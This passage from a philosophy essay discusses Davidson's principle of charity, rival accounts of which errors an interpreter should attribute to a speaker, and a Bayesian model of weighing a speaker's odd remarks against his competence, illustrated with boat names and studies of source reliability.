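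A more damaging objection, which Ludwig made in 1992, uses an interpreter who is wrong about everything. If she could also interpret Kurt by finding agreement, the same reasoning would prove that most of Kurt's beliefs are false. To accept the omniscient interpreter and reject this one, we need a reason to think nobody could be wrong about everything, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Thorpe concedes that the omniscient interpreter argument fails for this reason. Ludwig and Lepore report that Davidson said in conversation that he wished he had never mentioned the omniscient interpreter.

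Thorpe thinks that Davidson did not need an omniscient interpreter. Any interpreter has to explain why Kurt says "Es regnet" in the circumstances in which he actually says it. If she is wrong about those circumstances, she has not explained it, just as someone with false beliefs about yesterday can't explain what happened yesterday. So she will agree with Kurt if she interprets him correctly, but agreeing with him is not enough to make her interpretation correct.

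This answers the case of the two brains, because neither has interpreted the other correctly. But it still depends on the claim that a speaker means and believes only what a well-informed interpreter could discover. McGinn rejects what follows from that claim, using the example of a brain in a vat that produces the sentence "There is a round red thing before me" whenever an electrode sends a certain voltage into it. By Davidson's method, he says, the sentence would mean that the electrode is sending that voltage, and it would be true. McGinn finds this incredible, since a person with a brain exactly like it could be looking at a tomato. Davidson's supporters accept the conclusion and say that the brain is right about its own surroundings.

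A listener needs to suppose that her companions are mostly right in order to understand them, whether or not philosophers can prove to a sceptic that they are.

### One odd sentence

Davidson's argument requires a speaker to be right about most things, but Reynolds stresses that "most" can't mean a majority by count, since nobody knows how to count beliefs. He takes Davidson to require broad agreement on many of the important topics, and he tests this on a person who knows no modern science and believes that a cloud is passing in front of the sun. This person may be wrong about what clouds and the sun are made of, but he knows that clouds bring rain and shade, that the sun gives light and heat, and that both are too far away to hit with a stone. These beliefs let us understand him as talking about clouds. If he also denied that clouds appear in the sky, we would start to doubt that he was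 talking about clouds.

Davidson sometimes seemed to set the limit on error too low. He suggested that perhaps nobody had ever really believed the earth was flat, because people so wrong about it might not have been thinking about the earth. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued at length against earlier philosophers who believed exactly that, and that it is more charitable to Aristotle to suppose he had real opponents. People who thought the earth was flat knew that it was under their feet, that crops grew in it and that it was very large, which is plenty of agreement by the standard of the cloud example.

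Davidson also said that a false belief depends on true ones. In *Thought and Talk* he wrote that there must be "endless true beliefs about the subject matter" before anyone can have a belief about it, right or wrong. Stoutland quotes this passage in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*. The interpreter can say that Kurt was wrong about the sprinkler only because she has charitably taken him to be right about rain on many other afternoons.

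Davidson's argument does not settle which of a speaker's odd sentences are errors. He imagined a speaker who often applies the word "blue" to things that most people call green, such as emeralds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on radical interpretation explains that we can decide either that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that either reading would do as long as the interpreter kept to it, and that nothing in the world would show one to be correct. Both readings make the speaker right about a great many other things, so both satisfy Davidson's condition, and it can't be a reason for choosing the one that makes her right about emeralds.

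Ludwig's version of the principle supports the same point more generally. He suggests applying charity as a constraint on whole theories of a speaker, so that any acceptable theory must count as true most of the speaker's general beliefs and most of the speaker's beliefs about his environment. Two theories of Kurt that differ over a single sentence will almost always both meet this constraint.

Philosophers sometimes ask more of charity than this. Some nominalists, who deny that numbers exist, conclude that ordinary arithmetic is strictly speaking false. One could try to refute them by arguing that a charitable interpreter must count people as right when they say there is a prime number between four and six. *Charity And Error-Theoretic Nominalism* examines whether any principle of charity is both strong enough to refute them and supported by argument. It concludes that the strong principle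 is probably false and offers a weaker one.

The listener on the quay also cannot determine from Davidson's kind of charity whether her companion has misused a word or misidentified the boat. She needs other evidence for that.

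## Which errors a charitable reading should leave in place

Davidson's condition that a speaker be right about most things can usually be met by many readings of him. As Jackman points out, Davidson's argument gives a listener no reason to prefer the reading that gives the speaker the most true beliefs over one that gives him slightly fewer. Even the reading with the most true beliefs may not make him mostly right. Suppose someone uses the name "Aristotle" to express fifteen beliefs, of which seven are true of one man and at most six are true of anyone else. By Wilson's rule, the name refers to the first man, although the other eight beliefs are false of him.

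Philosophers have variously proposed that a listener choosing between readings should prefer the one on which the speaker has more true beliefs, is more rational, thinks more like the listener, or knows more. These proposals differ mainly over which apparent errors the listener should remove by reinterpreting the speaker's words, and which she should accept as errors.

### Four proposals

The oldest proposal extends Wilson's rule from names to all words, so that the correct reading is the one that makes the most of a speaker's accepted sentences true. A listener can apply it without any theory of the speaker's mind, since she needs to know only which sentences he accepts and what the facts are. But *Charity And Error-Theoretic Nominalism* points out that she could make the speaker right every time by taking each sentence he accepts to mean that 1 = 1. Requiring the reading to be simple and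 easy to learn would not exclude this one. The listener has to add some further condition, perhaps that people find their language useful.

According to Siantonas, Robert Williams (2020) holds that the correct reading is the one that makes the speaker as rational as possible. On such a reading, the speaker's beliefs fit his evidence, and his actions make sense given what he believes and wants. A rational person with misleading evidence will believe something false, so a listener who follows this rule can leave reasonable errors in place. One objection, pressed by Alvin Goldman, is that we often rightly ascribe inconsistent beliefs to people. An author may believe every sentence in her book and also sensibly believe that the book contains a mistake. Williams could reply that she is perfectly rational. But then a listener needs to know what rationality requires to use the rule, and Siantonas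 complains that Williams leaves most of this open.

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in 1973. Under it, a listener chooses the reading that makes the relations among the speaker's beliefs, his desires and the world as similar as possible to those in her own case. She asks what she would have believed in his place, and attributes that belief to him even if it is false. David Lewis (1974) included a similar requirement in a general account of belief, desire and meaning. He held that we should represent a speaker as believing what he ought to believe, which Lewis took to be what we believe, or perhaps what we would have believed in the speaker's place.

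An advantage of the principle of humanity is that people already predict each other's reactions by imagining themselves in the same situation. But it is hard to say how much of the speaker's situation the listener should imagine sharing. If she imagines only standing where he stands, she keeps her own education and eyesight and will expect too much of him. If she imagines having his entire history and temperament, she will end up believing whatever he believes, and she can't use the principle to choose between readings.

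Timothy Williamson proposed in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), and again in a 2007 book, that charity should maximize knowledge instead of truth. In the version that *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization* states and then criticizes, an interpretation is correct to the extent that it maximizes the number of the speaker's judgments that amount to knowledge. The advantage is that lucky guesses don't count. Williamson complains that Davidson's principle would favor a translation on which Stone Age people assented to many truths of quantum mechanics, so long as the translation happened to fit the structure of their language. Williamson's rule would not favor it on those grounds, because those people had no way to know any quantum mechanics.

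Siantonas objects to choosing between readings by counting how much the speaker knows on each. A traveller can find out about trains by reading the timetable boards or by eavesdropping on the station staff. The boards are the better source, even if they are sometimes wrong and the gossip is sometimes right. A listener deciding whether the traveller believes the boards or the gossip should therefore normally choose the boards. But on a day when the boards are unusually inaccurate, a count of what he knows could favour the gossip. Siantonas would have her choose the reading on which the speaker's habits of thought are best suited to gaining knowledge.

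### The martini drinker in the garden

In Grandy's test case, a guest who has just arrived at a party says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he is not a philosopher. The only man at the party drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden.

The guest would be right if he were thinking of the man in the garden, but Grandy rejected this interpretation because the guest has no idea that man exists. It is better to attribute a false belief we can explain than a true one we can't. The false belief about the drink is easy to explain, since almost anyone coming through the door would have made the same mistake.

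The guest knows what a martini is, but he is mistaken about what is in the glass. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson discusses Keith Donnellan's example of Jones, who says "Smith's murderer is insane" about a man he wrongly believes killed Smith. Davidson accepts that Jones refers to the man he has in mind, but insists that the words "Smith's murderer" still refer to whoever murdered Smith. Similarly, the guest's sentence is literally true because of the man in the garden, but the belief he wanted to express is false. A listener who checks only the sentence will credit him with knowledge he doesn't have.

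The rationality and knowledge proposals support Grandy's verdict. The guest has no evidence about the man in the garden, so it would be irrational for him to have an opinion of that man, and he can't know anything about him. He does know where the man in view is standing and what he is wearing. Even counting true statements gives the right result if the guest keeps talking. Suppose he adds that the man with the martini is wearing a green jacket and leaning on the piano. Both statements are true of the man in view and false of the man in the garden.

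### Weighing beliefs instead of counting them

Counting works badly even with longer conversations because, as Reynolds said, nobody knows how to count beliefs. Someone who believes that John has exactly three dogs must also accept that he has more than one, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end. Jackman replaces the count with weights, which he applies to what he calls a speaker's commitments: her explicit beliefs, her unspoken assumptions, and whatever follows from either.

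On Jackman's version of charity, more entrenched commitments have more weight, and the correct reading makes true the most entrenched set of commitments that can all be true together. One commitment is more entrenched than another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of the two is false.

His example is a man who feels drops falling on his head in the street and says "It is raining", when the drops are condensation from air conditioners. If this happens to him often, a listener could make many of his remarks true by taking "rain" to cover the drips. But he would withdraw those remarks as soon as he saw where the water was coming from, and would still believe that rain doesn't come from air conditioners. So the listener should conclude that he means rain by "rain" and is often wrong about the weather.

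Some speakers may have circular preferences and would give up one belief to save a second, the second to save a third, and the third to save the first. Jackman accepts that there may be no definite answer to what such a speaker means. He thinks this is harmless as long as we would also find the speaker's meaning unclear.

Jackman defends the rule by considering how people interpret themselves. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs conflict keeps the one she holds more firmly and decides she was wrong about the other. He argues that understanding her means interpreting her as she would interpret herself if she knew what we know. The rule lets a listener leave very large errors in place. For example, Jackman notes that the principle of charity gives an atheist no reason to interpret people who accept "God exists" as fellow atheists.

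### Gödel and Schmidt

Saul Kripke's case about Gödel is harder for anyone who chooses a reading by counting truths. Gödel is famous for proving that arithmetic is incomplete, roughly that no workable set of axioms will settle every question about whole numbers. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had actually proved this, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. If a student's only opinion about Gödel is that he proved the theorem, then in Kripke's story that opinion is false of Gödel and true of Schmidt.

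By Wilson's rule, the student's word "Gödel" refers to Schmidt, who proved the theorem in Kripke's example, so her belief is true. Kripke thought it obvious that she is talking about Gödel and is wrong about him. On his view, she is using the right name but has a false belief. Her error is blameless, since anybody who trusted the same textbooks would share it. Williamson's rule also takes her to be talking about Gödel. If her opinion were about Schmidt, it would be true only by luck and so would not be knowledge, because none of her teachers had ever heard of him. But if "Gödel" refers to Gödel, she does know that her textbook credits him with the theorem.

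Jackman can also reach Kripke's answer by looking at what the student takes for granted. People assume that memory and hearsay connect them with the things they remember and hear about. Someone who remembers meeting Peter assumes that she met him. If a hermit nobody had heard of turned out to fit everything we believe about the ancient philosopher Thales, we would not conclude that we had been talking about the hermit. The student relies on the same assumption about names. If she learned the truth about the manuscript, she would say that Gödel was a thief, not that "Gödel" had been her name for Schmidt.

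Jackman takes the belief a speaker gives up, when she finds that two of her beliefs conflict, as evidence of what she was committed to. If the student responded to the news by calling Schmidt "Gödel", Jackman would have to say that she had meant Schmidt. This partly answers critics who may reasonably suspect that he can rescue his rule from any example by supposing another unspoken commitment.

### Arthritis in the thigh

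Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who knows a fair amount about his arthritis. He correctly believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He tells his doctor that he fears the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his opinion and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

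Burge then imagined the same man in a different community. His body, his pains and the sounds he hears and makes are the same up to when he tells the doctor. But the doctors and dictionaries there use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints, including some outside the joints, which philosophers call "tharthritis". The man's remark about his thigh would not express the false belief that he has arthritis there, and Burge thinks he would have no beliefs about arthritis at all. Since only other people's use of the word differs, what a person thinks must depend partly on how the people around him use words.

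This case is harder than the others to classify as a wrong word or a wrong belief. The speaker could have corrected his mistake with any dictionary, so he understands the word imperfectly. On Burge's account he also has a false belief about arthritis, because he uses the word as a member of a community in which it means arthritis.

Counting truths favours reading the patient's "arthritis" as tharthritis, since his opinion about his thigh is then true, and so is nearly everything else he says about the disease. Rationality doesn't settle the matter. He picked the word up in casual conversation or reading, and nothing he came across suggested that it applied only to joints, so he is reasonable on either reading. Knowledge may favour tharthritis too, since the additional true belief could count as knowledge. *Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism* argues more generally that neither maximizing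 truth nor maximizing knowledge fits well with externalism, the view that what people think and mean depends partly on their surroundings.

Davidson rejected Burge's conclusion, and Jackman's *Individualism and Interpretation* collects his replies. Davidson held that speakers usually try to use words as their listeners do, because that is how they are most likely to be understood, and that other people's usage matters only because of this intention. He also complained that letting dictionaries or better-educated people decide what someone means brings "an elitist norm" into the theory of meaning. He thought that saying the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh is the lazy way of reporting the belief. On Davidson's view, the patient meant something of his own by "arthritis", and when the patient gave way to the doctor, he changed his use of the word so that they could communicate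 more easily.

Jackman thinks that Davidson's own premise supports Burge in this case. The patient is consulting a doctor about a disease, so he surely intends to use its name as doctors do. He is saying, roughly, that there is something doctors call "arthritis" and that he thinks he has it in his thigh. If he were instead grumbling to his brother that cold weather makes his arthritis worse, he might mean only the pain in his knuckles and thigh. If someone insists on calling stools "chairs" after people have told him that nobody else does, it would be perverse to say that he has a false belief about stools.

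The patient's reaction to the doctor's correction is the best evidence against Davidson's account. He drops his opinion about his thigh and asks what else might be wrong with him. If he had meant tharthritis, his opinion would have been true, the doctor would have told him only that doctors use the word differently, and he would have had no reason to do either. Jackman's weights explain his reaction. The patient expects to learn about his own disease from news reports and from his doctor, and he can do so only if he means by "arthritis" what they mean. He would sooner give up one idea about his thigh than that expectation.

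Davidson was once closer to this position. He wrote that he would mean porcupine by "porcupine" even if he applied the word to both porcupines and echidnas, and he attributed this to the social character of language.

### A nice derangement of epitaphs

Mrs Malaprop, a character in Richard Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals* (1775), is indignant about a letter that mocks her for using hard words she doesn't understand. She replies by boasting of "a nice derangement of epitaphs", by which she means a nice arrangement of epithets.

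Davidson was struck by how little trouble listeners have with malapropisms. They notice that the literal reading is absurd, and the similarity in sound leads them to the right word. He described the listener as starting with a prior theory, which is how she expects to interpret this speaker, and moving to a passing theory, which is how she does interpret him on this occasion. In her passing theory, "epitaph" means whatever "epithet" normally means. Davidson concluded that successful communication doesn't require speakers to share conventions learned beforehand.

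People can't mean whatever they like by their words. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty tells Alice "There's glory for you" and claims to mean "There's a nice knockdown argument for you." According to Davidson, he can't have meant this, because he knew that Alice had no way of working it out. But when Donnellan ended a reply to a critic with the same sentence, he did mean that he had a nice knockdown argument, since his readers knew the story.

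Ernest Lepore and Matthew Stone think that Davidson drew the wrong conclusion from malapropisms. Their example is a speaker who calls a fancy bowl a "soup latrine". Listeners could tell from the situation alone that she meant some sort of vessel, but they arrive at "tureen" because it is an ordinary English word that sounds like "latrine" and has a suitable meaning. On this view, the speaker was trying to use a shared word and produced the wrong one. Davidson's defenders answer that the word she was trying to produce might be one she uses in her own way. Either way, the listener should reinterpret the sentence but still recognize that she used the wrong word.

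Mrs Malaprop's boast is still false after the listener corrects the words, because she does not arrange epithets nicely and the letter was right about her. The listener reinterprets the sentence to find the mistaken opinion Mrs Malaprop actually holds, not to make the sentence true. Wilson's rule would give this reading no credit, but the principle of humanity would, since vain people often overrate themselves in this way. The slip with "epitaphs" is also evidence about her command of words, which is the subject under discussion.

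The patient and Mrs Malaprop both misuse a word, and both would like to use words as educated people do. We should reinterpret only her word, because a literal reading makes sense of most of what he thinks but little of what she thinks. If the patient means arthritis by "arthritis", he has many true beliefs about the disease and one false one. If Mrs Malaprop means inscriptions on tombs by "epitaphs", her boast has nothing to do with the letter, and nearly everything she would say with the word becomes absurd.

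Another of Davidson's examples has the same pattern. A man says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. The listener soon stops attributing beliefs about hippopotamuses to him and decides that he means oranges.

The two speakers would also respond differently to correction. If someone explained to Mrs Malaprop what an epitaph is, she might change her word, but she would keep her high opinion of her language. The patient, when corrected, changes his opinion about his thigh. A listener who can't correct the speaker may still have some idea of how the speaker would respond.

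The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. A doctor who charitably decided that the patient meant tharthritis would agree with him, and the patient might go home with the wrong idea of what was causing his pain.

### What the speaker could have known

In all four cases the listener reaches the right reading by considering what the speaker was in a position to know. The guest couldn't see into the garden, and the student had only her textbooks. The patient had heard about arthritis in casual conversation. Mrs Malaprop had picked up impressive words without learning what they mean, but she did know that she was talking about language. Charity that only maximizes truth doesn't take these facts into account. The principle of humanity, the rationality rule and Williamson's rule all do, and so do Jackman's weights when the speaker's trust in other people is among his firmest commitments. Davidson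 allowed for errors that can be explained, and often said that charity should minimize inexplicable error.

To judge what the patient "could have known," the listener should ask what a person with his experience would probably have learned, which may be much less than he could have found out with effort. The patient could have looked in a dictionary, but most people don't look up a word they have used for years.

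McGinn's example of the ancients who thought stars were holes in the dome of the sky that let in light shows how large an error a listener may have to leave in place. Almost everything they believed about the nature of stars was false, but they could see the lights and follow their movements, and they had no way of finding out what the lights were. A translator should report that they were wrong about stars rather than look for something else in their world that really was a hole. But if an astronomer says at a public lecture that stars are holes in the sky, her audience should suspect a joke or a metaphor, because she has had every opportunity to learn otherwise.

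## Weighing what was meant against what the speaker knows

The astronomer's audience has good reason to think she is joking about the stars, but her remark is also at least slight evidence that she knows less than they supposed. A listener can weigh the two possibilities together by asking how likely the astronomer would be to say those words under each combination of meaning and competence.

The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, which relates the prior probability of a hypothesis to its posterior:

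P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". To apply the rule, a listener lists the possible hypotheses and multiplies the prior of each by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. She then divides each product by the sum of the products, which is P(E).

### The yawl in numbers

Suppose the listener on the quay is sure of what she saw and heard, and her companion is sincere. When he calls the ketch a yawl, he may have meant something true, either because he uses the word in his own way or because he said the wrong word by accident. Otherwise, he is mistaken about the boat. Competence here means knowledge of the subject, not command of words.

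The numbers in this example are invented. The listener starts 98% sure that her companion is competent. Four percent of any speaker's remarks about boats sound false but are true as he meant them, whether or not he is competent. A competent speaker is plainly wrong 1% of the time, and an incompetent one 36% of the time.

| Companion | What he did | Prior × chance of the remark | Product | Posterior |
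|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Meant something true | 0.98 × 0.04 | 0.0392 | 0.69 |
| Competent | Made a mistake | 0.98 × 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.17 |
| Incompetent | Meant something true | 0.02 × 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |
| Incompetent | Made a mistake | 0.02 × 0.36 | 0.0072 | 0.13 |

The two rows in which he meant something true add up to about 0.70, so the listener should favour the charitable reading. The two rows in which he is competent add up to about 0.86, so she now puts the chance that he is incompetent at about one in seven, up from one in fifty, even though she thinks he probably meant something true.

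The odd-sounding remark lowers the probability that her companion is competent, because an incompetent speaker makes such a remark 40% of the time and a competent one 5% of the time. Before the remark, the odds that her companion was competent were 49 to 1. An incompetent speaker is eight times as likely to make the remark, so the odds fall to about 6 to 1.

An hour later, he calls a cutter a sloop. Both boats have one mast and differ in their sails, so this remark involves a different pair of words and a different judgement. Dividing the odds by eight again lowers the probability that he is competent to about 0.43, and the charitable reading of the new remark has a probability of only about 0.40. The charitable reading of the first remark also falls from 0.70 to 0.40, because it depended largely on her confidence that he knows boats.

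The philosopher Robert Fogelin described a similar effect with an imaginary man, Henry, who tells one mildly surprising story after another about meeting celebrities. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, quotes Fogelin's conclusion that in the end we would not believe any of the stories on Henry's word alone. We might have believed the first story if he had stopped there.

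If the listener on the quay had started out only 80% sure that her companion could tell boats apart, a single odd remark would lower that probability to one in three. The charitable reading would also have a probability of one in three, so she should conclude that he was probably mistaken.

### Why competence should not be reset

A charitable listener may be tempted to reason that her companion probably meant something true, so he did not make a mistake, so she has no reason to doubt him. She then returns her estimate of his competence to 0.98 before his next remark.

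Her error is to treat a conclusion that is 70% likely as if it were certain. If she does this every time, she discards the evidence from each odd remark before hearing the next, so she will give the charitable reading a probability of 0.70 however many she hears. By the third independent remark, she should give it about 0.16 and think it only about 9% likely that he is competent. Quine's comparison of silliness with bad translation can go wrong in the same way if a translator repeats it for each sentence without revising her estimate of how often this speaker says silly things.

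She could ask him what he meant. If he says that the small mast is ahead of the rudder and that people at home call such a boat a yawl, her trust in his competence returns to 0.98, because competent and incompetent speakers were equally likely to use a word oddly. If he says that the small mast is behind the rudder, her trust falls to about 0.58. The first answer has a 70% chance and the second a 30% chance, so the weighted average is 0.86, which is the right level of trust before she asks.

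He can also regain credibility without explaining himself. In this example, a competent speaker makes an unremarkable, correct remark about a boat 95% of the time and an incompetent speaker does so 60% of the time, so each such remark raises the odds that he is competent by a factor of about 1.6. Five of them would make up for one odd remark.

### When a report raises trust in its source

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the listener knows exactly what the speaker is claiming but not whether it is true or how reliable the speaker is. The best-known model comes from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). According to *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020), a reliable source in this model always reports the truth, while an unreliable source affirms the claim with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not it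 is true.

If *h* is the probability of the claim before the report and *r* the probability that the source is reliable, the listener's trust after the source affirms the claim is:

*h* × *r* ÷ (*h* × *r* + *a* × (1 − *r*))

A reliable source affirms the claim only if it is true, so the chance that it does so is *h*, the claim's probability beforehand. An unreliable source affirms it with chance *a*. The affirmation therefore raises trust in the source if *h* is greater than *a* and lowers it if *h* is smaller.

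Suppose that a claim has a probability of 0.3, that its source has a 0.5 probability of being reliable, and that an unreliable source would affirm the claim with probability *a* = 0.5 whether or not it is true. When the source affirms the claim, the probability that the source is reliable falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, while the probability of the claim rises from 0.3 to about 0.56. If another such source independently affirms the claim, the probability that the first source is reliable rises to about 0.53, above its initial 0.5.

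In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) found this pattern in people's judgements. They told 100 people that the UK stock market had a 5% chance of crashing in any six-month period, and then that an economist was completely certain of a crash within six months. On average, participants became more confident of a crash and less confident in the economist. When two more economists predicted a crash, participants' trust in the first economist recovered, although she had said nothing more.

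Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether a single odd claim lowers trust. In one scenario, a man claims that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Among 131 participants, odd claims like this lowered ratings of the speaker's reliability by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and expected claims raised them by about half a point. When they repeated the experiment with 79 people, expected claims again raised the ratings, but odd claims lowered them by only about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change. In a further experiment, which never mentioned reliability, people found a speaker's second claim less convincing after an odd first claim than after an expected one. People seem to adjust their trust as the model predicts, but the evidence that they lower it is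 less consistent than the evidence that they raise it.

### Improbable claims and odd ones

A claim can be very improbable without counting against the person who makes it. In McGrew's example, a witness reports that ticket 1 won a fair lottery with a hundred tickets. The claim had a probability of only 0.01, but a witness who was wrong about the result would be no more likely to name ticket 1 than any other. If the listener was 75% sure beforehand that the witness would report truthfully, she should still be 75% sure of that after the report, and should also be 75% sure that ticket 1 won. Bovens and Hartmann's model gives the same result if *a*, the probability that an unreliable witness would make this report, is also 0.01. If she carelessly left *a* at 0.5, this ordinary report would lower her trust in the witness to about 6%.

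Suppose a second, equally trustworthy witness independently says that ticket 2 won. Ticket 2 is much less likely to have won than ticket 1, because the first witness has already named ticket 1. McGrew calculates that the listener's trust in the second witness should fall from 0.75 to about 0.43, while the probability that ticket 2 won rises from about 1 in 400 to the same 0.43. She distinguishes claims that are improbable only because they are specific from claims that are improbable by type. Meeting a neighbour called June with a collie called Daisy is improbable only because any precise description of a walk is. If the animal were an elephant, the claim would be improbable by type, and a listener would reasonably question the speaker's reliability.

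If the companion meant it literally when he called the ketch a yawl, he made an improbable kind of claim, because anyone on the quay could see where the small mast stands. If he meant only that the boat has a small mast ahead of the rudder, his claim was almost certain beforehand and should not lower the listener's trust in his eyesight. Bovens and Hartmann's rule doesn't determine which claim he made, so she needs the joint calculation.

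McGrew also objects that no real witness is either perfect or random. A witness with poor eyesight still tends to report something close to the truth, and even a liar does not answer at random. Merdes and colleagues accept that the model does not realistically describe how people come to say things, but defend it as a minimal picture that a listener can form of someone she knows nothing about. The yawl example avoids part of this problem, since its competent companion is wrong 1% of the time.

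Erik Olsson's model allows for sources of every degree of reliability, including those that are wrong more often than right. A listener who is sure that a source is always wrong could learn as much from it as from one that is always right. Collins and colleagues found some support for this. People believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable speaker, such as a drug addict recommending a cough remedy.

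### The listener's own mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the listener saw the boat and heard the word correctly. Suppose instead that 2% of the time she misjudges a boat or mishears a remark, so that something ordinary and true sounds false to her. This adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an odd-sounding remark from either kind of speaker. The probability of the charitable reading falls to about 0.52, and a mistake by her, at about 0.26, becomes slightly more likely than a mistake by her companion, at about 0.22. The probability that he is competent falls only to 0.89.

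If she is new to boats and makes such mistakes 10% of the time, by far the most likely explanation is that she has made one now, with a probability of about 0.64. Her estimate of her companion's competence falls only slightly, to about 0.94. A novice who hears an expert say something strange has little evidence against the expert, but she also has little reason to look for an unusual meaning in his words.

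The same kind of reasoning applies to mishearing. In *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025) describe a listener who weighs how plausible each possible sentence is against how likely it is that errors, whether the speaker's or her own, turned it into the one she perceived. People with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, are more likely than others to replace an implausible sentence with a plausible one. Ryskin and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that they have learned to expect to mishear.

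### Expertise and trustworthiness

A broker who calls a ketch a yawl may know it is a ketch and intend to mislead. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) splits a source's reliability into expertise and trustworthiness, and uses a Bayesian model to describe how the two affect the force of an expert's opinion. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing such opinions were broadly fitted the model's predictions. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch define expertise as the capacity to give accurate information about a topic and trustworthiness as the intention to give it.

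People treat both a speaker's intentions and their expertise as important. In *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation* (Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues, 2024), 232 participants read claims that an invented medical product worked. Each claim came from a doctor or a musician who was either a friend or an enemy of the listener. Participants found the friendly doctor most convincing and the hostile musician least. The hostile doctor and the friendly musician fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other.

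Suppose that the broker would falsely call a ketch a yawl 10% of the time to make a sale, whether or not he can tell the boats apart. The probabilities are then the same as they were for the novice listener. The most likely explanation is that he is lying, at about 0.64, and the probability that he can tell the boats apart falls only to about 0.94. The charitable reading has a probability of about 0.25, lower than it had for the companion. The listener should still think that the broker knows boats, but should not rely on his word when buying one.

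The 2024 study also tested a version of charity about reasoning, which says that a listener should assume others will draw the same conclusions from the same evidence as she would, unless she has reason to think otherwise. The researchers asked some participants how convinced they were by an argument, and others how convinced a person in the dialogue should be. The average ratings were 46 and 47 out of 100. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, but the participants knew nothing about the people in the dialogues, while a listener who has just heard two odd remarks has evidence about the speaker.

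### Where the numbers come from

No one has counted how often competent sailors call a ketch a yawl, but the listener can draw some conclusions without exact figures. If an incompetent speaker is more likely than a competent one to make a remark that sounds like this, hearing it should lower her opinion of the speaker's competence, whichever reading she prefers.

Other conclusions depend heavily on the figures. If a competent speaker is plainly wrong 3% of the time instead of 1%, the probability of the charitable reading falls from 0.70 to 0.52, but the probability that the speaker is competent falls less than before, to 0.90. A listener who remembers that experts make ordinary mistakes will attribute more errors to them, but each error will lower the listener's opinion of them less.

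Competent and incompetent speakers are also probably not equally likely to say something odd but true as they meant it. Someone who knows boats usually knows their names, so odd words might be twice as common among the incompetent. In that case, a companion's explanation that he meant something true returns the estimate of his competence only to 0.96. But someone who can't tell boats apart will say true things about them less often, whatever words he uses. If that halves an incompetent speaker's probability of making such a remark, the same explanation raises the estimate to 0.99. The example treats these opposing effects as if they cancelled out.

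For court cases, Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026) make the expert responsible for the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each of two hypotheses, and the judge responsible for the prior. A listener on a quay has to supply both, and can easily choose figures that suit the conclusion she wants. She can guard against this by estimating, before she considers what the speaker has just said, how often such a person is wrong.

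### Whether the remarks are independent

The steep fall after two odd remarks depends on the remarks being independent, meaning that once the listener knows whether her companion is competent, learning why he made one remark gives her no information about why he made the other. This is plausible if one remark is about a ketch and the other about a cutter, but much less so if he calls a second ketch a yawl. A man from Salcombe will call every ketch a yawl, so hearing him do it ten times is no more evidence of ignorance than hearing it once.

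Suppose that the 4% represents speakers who always use "yawl" in this way, and that mistakes still happen independently on each occasion. After he calls a second ketch a yawl, the probability of the charitable reading rises to about 0.93 and the estimate of his competence to about 0.92. The corresponding figures for two unrelated remarks were 0.40 and 0.43. Using one word oddly but consistently is good evidence that the speaker gives it an unusual meaning. A listener who counts every instance against him makes the opposite mistake to the listener who keeps resetting the estimate of his competence.

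Several speakers can also share a source of error. When Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch told participants that all three economists had studied at the same school, which had a bad reputation, participants trusted the economists less and thought a crash less likely.

Merdes and colleagues raise a further difficulty with keeping track of reports one at a time. After a listener hears a report, her opinions of the claim and of the source depend on each other. If she stores them as two separate numbers, she loses that connection, and her final opinion can depend on the order in which the reports arrived. The listener on the quay might remember only "0.70 that he meant something true" and "0.86 that he is competent". If he later explained what he meant by "yawl", she would not know to raise the second number to 0.98.

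Their simulations also suggest that a listener may gain little by adjusting her trust in a source. Simulated listeners heard ten reports from one source about a single claim and had no initial opinion on whether it was true. Some revised their trust after every report, and others kept it fixed at about two-thirds. Both groups ended up with almost equally accurate beliefs, and neither learned to recognize a source that was usually wrong. Listeners who knew beforehand how often such claims were true estimated the source's reliability better, but this made their beliefs only a little more accurate.

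This does not justify the listener who keeps resetting her estimate of her companion's competence, because she can see the boat for herself. A simulated listener could judge the source only by whether its reports agreed with one another and with beliefs the listener had largely taken from that source. Someone hearing a plumber describe the inside of a boiler she has never seen is in much the same position. She will learn more about his competence from whether his previous customers have hot water than from how plausible his explanation sounds.

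## How listeners treat implausible statements in experiments

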